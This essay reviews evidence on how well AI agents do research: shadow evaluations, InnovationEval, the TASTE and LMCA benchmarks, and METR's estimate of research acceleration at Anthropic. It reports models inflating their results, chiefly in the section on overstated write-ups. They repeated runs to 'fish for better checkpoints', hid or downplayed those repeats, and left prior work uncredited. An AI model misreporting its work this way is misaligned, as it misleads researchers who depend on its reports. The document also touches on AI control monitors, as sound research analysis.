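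Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record in the speedrun. It had more computing power this time, roughly 1,700 GPU-hours over nearly nine days on eight processors. The likeliest explanation for the different results is that the speedrun rewards many small refinements of known techniques, and SDPO is not a small refinement. Anthropic's deliberate limits on Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research may also have contributed; Kirgis and colleagues cite these limits as their reason for not using it in their main runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15% is therefore the safer guide to what models of that generation could do.

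### Write-ups that overstated the results

Both models in InnovationEval presented their work as better than it was. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. The transcripts show that both knew these repeats would exaggerate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its own. Both also described their methods at length as new, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work that their reasoning showed they had drawn on.

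Checking an agent's results takes up some of whatever time the agent saves a researcher. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves before they could tell that the agents had achieved almost nothing.

The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce every number. Subagents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught the error each time. Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible overall mark but praised its honesty and thought it sometimes overstated its limitations.

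Both studies used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference. In the shadow evaluation, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The tasks probably matter more. Agents in InnovationEval had to raise a score, which a lucky run can do, whereas those in the shadow evaluations had to satisfy reviewers who objected to unsupported claims. This explanation would also fit the repeated submissions in the Arcadia runs. With so few runs it remains a guess, but researchers could easily test it by giving the same model the same question under both kinds of judging.

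### When the models already knew the answer

While Epoch AI was completing its study, developers released models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Owen and Bye ran two of them anyway. Because these models had probably already seen the paper's idea, the runs tested only whether they could make it work.

GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, though it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. It then claimed a different change as its main novelty, though that change contributed little to its score. In a separate experiment, the older Fable 5 was given the text of the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so having the right idea was not enough to reproduce it.

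This is compatible with the scores around 90% on PaperBench and the smooth engineering in the shadow evaluations. An agent can earn much of its PaperBench score by writing and running the right code, and the praise for the agents' engineering meant that the experiments ran. A training method also has to produce a gain, which may not appear until someone has found suitable settings, and a subtle bug can give the same poor results as a bad idea.

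Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after negative experiments, but people had already shown that the method works, so the fault was probably in the implementation or the settings. The agents in the shadow evaluations also dropped ideas after a few discouraging tests, but in those cases nobody had an independent result to show whether the idea was sound. Some of those ideas may have been better than the papers that replaced them.

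### The AI Scientist and blind review

Agents had papers accepted before any of these tests. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Its system, AI Scientist-v2, had proposed the hypotheses, run the experiments in a branching search and written up the results. The reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One of the three scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology then reported that ACL, a major conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped reply to the reviewers.

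Both systems passed and Claude Opus 4.8 failed, even though both used older models. Much of the explanation must be that the two systems were held to a lower standard. Workshops usually require less than main conferences, and a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question will miss problems that stand out to someone who has worked on it for months.

Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some of the same submissions to two separate committees. As Kirgis and colleagues summarise the results, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Developers of automated systems can benefit from this because papers cost them little to produce. If each weak paper has a chance p of acceptance, the chance that at least one of n gets in is:

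P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each submission has a 15% chance of acceptance, three submissions give a 39% chance of at least one acceptance, and ten give 80%. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, which makes its result easier to interpret than an acceptance reported alone, but one success in three is weak evidence of how reliably the system produces good work.

| Design | Who or what judges | What a success would mean | Main weakness |
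|---|---|---|---|
| Author grading (shadow evaluations) | Researchers who have already answered the question | The agent made real progress on that question | Slow, and the authors may favour their own approach |
| Score matching (InnovationEval) | A program, with people checking for copying and lucky runs | The agent improved a method as much as people did | Works only for questions with a score |
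| Blind review (the AI Scientist) | Reviewers who don't know the author | The paper met the usual standard of the venue | Noisy, and developers can leave out rejections |

Author grading suits alignment best, because many of the field's questions have no score to match and few people are qualified to review the answers. But each evaluation takes experts days of work and requires a supply of good unpublished papers, since newer models may have been trained on a paper once it is public. InnovationEval had this problem before Epoch AI published the results.

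### How much two papers can show

The shadow evaluations comprise five runs, including two pilots without extended reasoning that the team never sent to the authors. Two rejections of two graded papers prove very little by themselves. An agent that succeeded half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and one that succeeded 77% of the time would do so slightly more than 5% of the time. The case for a real weakness depends on the details of the runs. Neither paper came close to acceptance, and in the logs, agents built on models from two companies made the same early commitments and ran undersized experiments on two unrelated questions. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an AI Village experiment in which agents post-trained a model and again chose poor data.

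The graders knew that an agent had written the papers, had answers of their own to defend, and were coauthors of the evaluation. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that the core team's public stance in the debate over self-improving AI could influence how they conduct the research, and say they want sceptics of that view on the core team next time. These biases may well have made the marks harsher. The agents' own reviewing subagent, which had no answer to defend, mostly returned "weak reject" where the graders wrote "reject" and "strong reject". It seems less likely that bias turned a good paper into these reviews, since the subagent had raised many of the same objections. Epoch AI's test, which was scored by a program, also found that agents fell far short of a human paper.

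A fairer complaint is that neither study had people attempt the same task under the same conditions. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. SDPO also succeeded, and Epoch AI did not compare the agents with the human projects that looked for a better training method and found none. Plenty of good researchers would fail to produce a conference paper in six days. The results therefore show that agents on a short deadline can't yet match successful human papers, but not that they do worse than a typical researcher would. Still, a shortage of time is unlikely to explain why one agent stopped seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.

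Better software around the model might also help. Before the experiments, eleven of the twelve coauthors thought that a stronger scaffold would or might rescue a failed run. The OpenClaw bug wiped part of the agent's working memory fourteen times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, but the two papers were about equally poor. More reasoning improved the literature reviews and the writing over the pilots but did not fix the main failures. After the pilots, the team also asked Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold, and it made sweeping changes based on a single example, much the same mistake the scaffold was supposed to prevent.

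As evidence that agents adapt poorly, Kirgis and colleagues cited a complex board game on which Claude Opus 4.8 and its contemporaries did not improve over 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models now improve substantially over ten attempts. The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked something close to this ability to learn from their own failures, so newer models may well do better there. However, a board game gives clear feedback on every attempt, and a research project often doesn't. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations on more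 papers with Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at least two of which already have successors.

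## Tests of choosing problems, designing evaluations and judging arguments

Problem formulation starts before there is a question to give an agent. The whole process is hard to test, but several groups have tested skills that go into it, such as designing an evaluation, judging an argument or picking the better of two proposals.

### Evaluations designed by models

Designing an evaluation means deciding what counts as success or failure, so it is close to problem formulation. METR asked models to design evaluations as part of the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. According to Newsroom America, which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none useful.

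The same article quotes METR as rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. That seems more favourable than Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar on work that calls for judgement.

These accounts can be reconciled. The rating probably describes the general standard of a model's designs, while usefulness depends on whether METR's researchers would want a particular design for their own work. A competent design may therefore still not be worth building. Faisal's wording is harsher than METR's, but a borderline rating also falls short of a clear pass.

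Usefulness can also stay near zero while skill improves. Suppose a useful design requires five separate decisions to be right, such as what to measure, what to compare it with and how to prevent cheating. A model that gets each one right 40% of the time produces a useful design about once in a hundred attempts. At 60% the rate is 8%, and at 80% it is 33%. Grading every design would show steady progress that counting only the useful ones would mostly miss at first. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* has a real example from alignment research, in which models built a small version of "AI safety via debate", where two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Models got better at building it long before their output would have looked useful to anyone working with them.

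The count of zero matters more than the year's improvement to a researcher who wants to delegate evaluation design today. The improvement matters more for a forecast, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experienced evaluators also reject plenty of their colleagues' ideas, so how bad zero is depends partly on how many human designs the same reviewers would have rejected.

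METR (2026) had found a related weakness in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5. On a research task that was more open-ended than METR's software tasks, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It was also tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and completed some that no previously tested public model had completed.

### Judging philosophical arguments

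METR also had models score philosophical arguments in November, and the models did worse than people. The task was probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) or a similar one, since METR (2026) had used LMCA in September to assess Claude Mythos 5.1.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, built LMCA to test reasoning about what they call conceptual questions. These have no answer that anyone can realistically look up and no accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress by arguing. Alignment has many such questions, including whether emergent misalignment should include harmful answers close to the training subject, which no experiment can decide.

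Cooper and colleagues work around the lack of answers by grading arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. Each item in the dataset pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of that text. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, including how central its target is, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct, and then give it an overall rating.

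One text presents an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness. In a better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do.

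According to Cooper and colleagues, Opus 4's mistake was fairly typical in that the model reached a wrong conclusion after little reasoning. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

Newer models are a good deal better. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined an enlarged LMCA, with 1,461 arguments, and two other tests. ACCoRD checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict the model's choice or the model has to deal with copies of itself. The index is a weighted average:

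CRI = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts disagree somewhat, so the best possible ratings would score only about 85. With full marks on the other two tests, the highest possible index score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest LMCA score, 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will begin to reach the benchmark's ceiling in about a year. Models have already nearly reached the ceiling on DTBench, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

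This is some of the best evidence that models are improving at work no program can check, although LMCA has two weaknesses. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments and many have no second rater, so a high score largely means agreement with one careful philosopher. In the first version of the dataset, critiques written by models were also disproportionately weak and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could have gained marks by recognising the style. The index covers only how well models judge arguments. Cooper and colleagues have a method for grading the arguments that models write, but those grades don't yet count towards the score.

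### Choosing between safety proposals

Research taste, the skill of picking questions and approaches that turn out to be worth pursuing, calls for more than sound argument. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposals that researchers prefer. They built the test in three stages:

1. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for four-month safety projects. Claude Opus 4.6 worked backwards to questions that might have motivated them, and the team added some of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions.
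2. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, strongly confident after discussion, had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

One of the 45 questions is what research would help a company whose tests show strong defences against prompt injection while new kinds of attack keep getting through.

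The researchers' first scores were almost useless as a standard because when one researcher preferred a proposal, others agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion helped only where the researcher was confident.

| Preferences between proposals for the same question | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
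| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, at least two points apart | 83% |

The last figure comes from fewer than 20 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 77% on the final benchmark, which also compares proposals written for different questions. They based this estimate on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person whose preference counted as correct.

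Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models scored no better than chance. Even the 60% could be partly luck. A model that guessed at random on the 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 such models would score about 60% on average. However, with more time to reason, Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it saw one proposal at a time, which suggests some real skill. The benchmark contains only the clearest cases, where picking the better proposal should be easiest.

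Many of the models' mistakes came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question, even though the models saw the same instructions as the researchers not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations still relied on it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on 18 same-question pairs. This habit is useful in an assistant, but it's a serious handicap in formulating problems, where the original question may need to change.

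Skill at judging arguments apparently doesn't carry over to choosing proposals. Opus 5, the best model on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, chose no better than chance. Most of what a reader needs to judge an argument is in the text, whereas the value of a proposal depends on facts that nobody has yet. In the discussions between researchers, the most common source of disagreement was different expectations about such facts, for example how well a technique would generalise (23%). Giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty accounted for another 21%, and misreading for 17%.

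A lab could therefore use models to find weak reasoning in a proposal, but it would still need people to choose the projects. Those people would often disagree, and TASTE can't show who is right, because its correct answers are opinions about projects nobody had carried out.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) checked such opinions against results. In a 2024 study, they had experts rate research ideas in language processing without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The experts rated the model's ideas as more novel, and many people took this as a sign that AI could already produce better research ideas than researchers.

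For the follow-up, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. People had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from. All scores are out of 10.

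| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the experiments, ratings of the AI ideas fell by almost two points overall, compared with about 0.6 for the human ideas. The larger drop for the AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. Ratings before the experiments poorly predicted ratings afterwards, and the AI ideas that had seemed more exciting tended to end up less exciting.

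Part of the reason is that reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results. Several wrote that an idea would make a good paper if the experiments succeeded, and scored it as though they would. Once the experiments were done, reviewers could see that a method was no better than a simple alternative, that it cost too much to run, or that an obvious comparison was missing.

AI ideas were also too ambitious for a three-month project. One proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost their planned human evaluation in this way. But the drop remained significant without those six, so excessive ambition explains only a small part of it.

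The shadow evaluations showed the same pattern, with promising first hypotheses but poor papers. They used a much newer model, so the problem probably persists, but the agents also carried out the ideas themselves and may have spoiled some good ones. Si and colleagues had people carry out the ideas, so their study is a better test of the ideas themselves. It needs repeating with current models, since it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024.

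Si and colleagues printed eight randomly chosen projects in full, and two of them were AI ideas about safety. One has a model generate possible attacks and prepare defences, and the other hides parts of a suspicious prompt. After the experiments, they scored 4.8 and 4.5 overall, well above the average of 3.97 for human ideas, though the one human safety idea among the eight scored 5.3. Both AI ideas were new defences against a problem that others had already described. All the ideas in the study were for prompting techniques on seven set topics, so neither the researchers nor the agents had to find a problem.

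Rating ideas one at a time also can't show that a model keeps proposing the same thing. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole spread of models' ideas with that of published papers. As with Anthropic's automated researchers, a method that makes up 98% of proposals may deserve a good score every time, but if everyone in a field proposed it, the field would discover little else.

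### Has an AI originated a framing?

There seems to be no documented case of researchers widely adopting an alignment concept, threat model or measure that an AI proposed first. Some systems have made partial progress toward this.

A-Evo, an autonomous training loop, is the most striking candidate. In June 2026 its developers reported that it had post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model over several weeks with no human involvement. It ranked eighth among about 4,000 entries in a public reasoning contest run by NVIDIA, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

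During training, the loop used an internal score to choose between versions of the model. In its weakest subject, new versions kept setting records on this score without improving on the external one. The loop detected the mismatch, stopped trying to maximise the internal score, and began to look for changes that lowered it but raised the external score. Its developers call this discovery as well as optimisation, because the loop changed what it counted as evidence.

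Noticing that a measure had stopped working is an achievement, since many human researchers have failed to do so, but the loop made this repair within an existing framing. It could detect the fault because it could compare its own score with an external one that NVIDIA had chosen. It never had to assess whether the contest was a good measure of reasoning. Alignment researchers often have no second score. For example, no leaderboard could have revealed conditional misalignment.

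Arcadia Impact's agents also made a repair when they designed harder backdoor tests, though they had no external score showing that one was needed. The agent in the personas study did a little more than repair when it trained models on the style of misaligned answers, but this was a new experiment on an existing concept, and its result is in doubt.

One of the proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote for TASTE comes closer to a new framing. It concerns AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against them. Researchers usually test a safeguard by giving an attacker its written specification. Opus 4.6 pointed out that a model inside the system could learn more, for example from response delays or signs that a monitor had asked it to try again, and proposed measuring how much such clues help an attacker. If they help a lot, researchers would have to report which clues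 the attacker could see in later control evaluations. But Opus 4.6 was answering a question that was already about how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss, and its proposal has yet to become an established part of control research.

### Why framings are hard to test

Reviewers rating proposals before the work was done would probably have undervalued emergent misalignment. Researchers found even the real results highly surprising, so few reviewers in 2024 would have expected a model trained on insecure code to recommend enslaving humanity. The discovery was also accidental, and a test based on proposals doesn't measure the ability to notice unexpected results.

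The value of a framing depends on what other people do with it later. Emergent misalignment mattered because other groups reproduced it, explained it and tried to prevent it, which took more than a year. Baig and colleagues note that some researchers measure taste by citations or publication. Both come too late to guide a choice of project, and both favor well-known authors and fashionable subjects. By the time a framing from a current model has had a fair chance to catch on, the model will be out of date. The lack of adopted AI framings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because models have only recently been able to write a decent proposal.

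It's also hard to say who deserves the credit. For TASTE, researchers wrote the original proposals, and Opus 4.6 turned them into questions. The team discarded the vague questions and added some of its own. Working from summaries of papers that people had supplied, Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Models and people filtered these proposals in several rounds. If one of the remaining proposals became a standard idea in alignment, Opus 4.6 would have written the text, but the idea might have come from the question, a paper or the choice among 80 drafts. Everyday use leaves even less of a record. A researcher who gets a useful suggestion from a chatbot, rejects nine others and develops the tenth over a month may honestly regard the result as their own.

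A more direct test would publish proposed framings from researchers and agents together, hide who wrote them, and check two years later which ones other groups had used. It would need many entries, since most framings by people aren't taken up by other groups either.

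## Measured research speed in laboratories and in public records

Models that can't yet pick a good project may still save a lot of time for people who can. Researchers can estimate this speedup by timing real tasks with and without AI, or by tracking how fast a laboratory or a whole field produces results. METR has done all of this since 2025, but almost always for software or capabilities research, so its results are only indirect evidence about alignment research.

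### Randomised trials with developers

In early 2025 METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each coding task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had actually made them about 20% slower, as METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) recalls in a note on research speed at Anthropic. The models of that time, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, and so is the slowdown. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a good reason to treat self-reports with caution.

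According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer models sped developers up in a follow-up study, but by then such trials had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to do that work much faster. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would cut four of them to 15 minutes each and make no difference to the other six. AI would then cut the total from ten hours to seven, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. If the developer kept those four tasks out of the trial, it would show no speed-up.

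Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. Three tasks that each used to take 90 minutes might now take two hours each because the developer keeps switching between them, yet the developer finishes all three in two hours instead of four and a half. METR has since looked for other methods, including automated analysis of agents' transcripts. Its pilot study on speeding up a fine-tuning script avoided the first problem by giving everyone the same task, but it compared a newer model with an older one, and nobody worked without AI.

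### From a faster task to a faster project

A trial measures the speed-up on one kind of task, and a research project consists of many kinds. If a share p of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up for the whole project is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding and running experiments take 60% of a project and AI makes them five times as fast, the project takes 0.4 + 0.6 / 5 = 0.52 of its former time, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If AI did that 60% instantly, the speed-up would be only 2.5 times, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

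| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10 |

Once AI has made a task several times faster, speeding it up further saves little time, and extending AI to other parts of the work helps more. Nadgir and colleagues found that people reproduced published results about 2.1 times as fast with an agent. If an alignment researcher spends a fifth of the week on reproduction, that speedup makes the week's work only about 12% faster.

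The formula is right only if people keep doing the same projects in the same way, and at Anthropic they haven't. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa points out that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, neither output nor the amount of code could more than double. An eightfold rise means that researchers now use far more code for each hour of other work.

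Kwa therefore prefers a model in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If coding used to take a share β of the time and people now produce M times as much code, the speed-up is M to the power β, or about 2.8 when β is one half and M is 8. Kwa's own estimate is lower, at roughly 2.5, because AI writes longer code for the same purpose and researchers have it write code they would never otherwise have bothered with, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The example in the table also comes out higher in this model, at 2.6 instead of 1.9, which is more than the earlier formula would give even if coding were instant.

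It can also be wrong in the other direction, because it counts finished projects regardless of their value. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time choosing questions and 60% on experiments, and half of her projects turn out to be useful. If AI makes the experiments five times as fast, she finishes 1.9 projects in the time that one used to take, and gets 1.9 times as many useful results. Now suppose she also halves the time she spends choosing, because experiments take so much less time. She finishes 3.1 projects, but if only a fifth of them are useful, she gets just 1.25 times as many useful results as before AI. At least 31% of these projects would have to be useful for her to get more useful results than if she had kept choosing as carefully as before.

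The benefit of running experiments faster depends on how easily a researcher can tell good projects from bad. If a program scores every attempt, she can try a hundred things and keep the best. But if a person has to read the results and decide whether they mean anything, extra experiments add to that work, which AI hasn't sped up. A survey by METR (2026) shows signs of this gap between speed and value. Its respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but an increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times.

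### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had its closest look at research speed inside a leading laboratory between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

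The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared this number's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores for unreleased models helped, because public releases show only part of what a company has built and when.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
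|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is less certain than its 95% interval suggests. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

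METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current increase, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. At 80%, AI alone would account for a speed-up of 1.8 if the pace has doubled, but only 1.24 if the true overall figure is 1.3. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the increase came from AI.

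Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could describe the kinds of evidence it had seen, but readers still largely have to trust its judgement that AI was the main cause.

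A second document provides a small check on that judgement. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from it that one leading indicator implied 1.97, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's private numbers were therefore close to METR's, but both came from much the same internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

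### What a doubling would imply about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more, perhaps ten times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her estimate takes three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If training compute is growing no faster than before, better algorithms must supply the whole increase. If the two used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to triple for the total to double. If compute used to contribute a third, it has to rise 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
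2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and AI adds only labour, then making discoveries k times as fast takes k² times the labour, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. This brings the figure to about 10.

Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that researchers do ten days of work in each calendar day, with thinking and meetings sped up as much as coding. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and judges even a factor of 4 very unlikely for the models Anthropic had at the time. In informal polls, Anthropic staff now estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her estimate.

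The first step is simple arithmetic, but the others depend heavily on the model. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight and treats all computing power as a single input. With that formula, a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour is enough to double the pace. Nobody has measured which formula describes Anthropic better.

Amdahl's law makes a tenfold figure even more demanding. Even if AI reduced the time for some tasks to zero, those tasks would have to make up at least 90% of the job for the whole job to go ten times as fast. Choosing what to try, interpreting results and talking to colleagues would have to fit into the remaining 10%, or go much faster too. Alternatively, researchers may no longer choose so carefully because they can test nearly everything. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some ideas had gone untested when each took a day or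 two to code, and that AI has led researchers to test many more. The tenfold figure may also be too high.

### The case for a smaller acceleration

The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. dprkay suspects that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and have since risen at about 1.6 times the old rate. Allowing ten weeks for the new models to affect research changes this to 1.7 times. dprkay accepts that the current rate may be about double the old one, but thinks it was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. If the lasting rate is 1.6 times the old one, the first two steps of Cotra's argument give a labour speed-up of only about 4 or 5 times.

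Others had gone further and argued that the pace hadn't changed at all apart from the jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that was a defensible reading of the public models, but that the scores of the unreleased ones rule it out. Those scores do not rule out a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay fitted the lines to a handful of models without access to the underlying data, so the 1.6 figure is only a possibility, but it is well within METR's own range of alternatives.

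Hiring is another possible explanation for the increase. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. More staff would also speed up progress without faster growth in training compute, so METR's strongest argument against other explanations doesn't rule out hiring. METR saw the headcount figures and still attributed most of the increase to AI, which is some evidence that hiring wasn't the main cause, but the redactions prevent outsiders from following its reasoning.

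Even the lower figures are higher than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. The evidence suggests that AI has sped up capabilities research at Anthropic substantially, probably by 1.3 to 2 times, and that a tenfold labour speed-up is speculative.

### Capabilities and alignment

METR limited its estimate to "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR contrasted these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. "Well-specified" describes the tasks the models can do. The research that produced the models may well have been messy in places, but its goal was mostly to raise scores on well-specified tasks, so it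 is a very large example of work towards a fixed score.

Within that work, people still seem to make the main decisions. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it soon might. In April, Anthropic said its own gains were in "engineering execution rather than research judgment", in a passage Kwa quotes from the Claude Mythos Preview documentation. That may have changed since. METR published no figures for separate stages of the work, so the speed-up in choosing experiments cannot be compared with the speed-up in running them.

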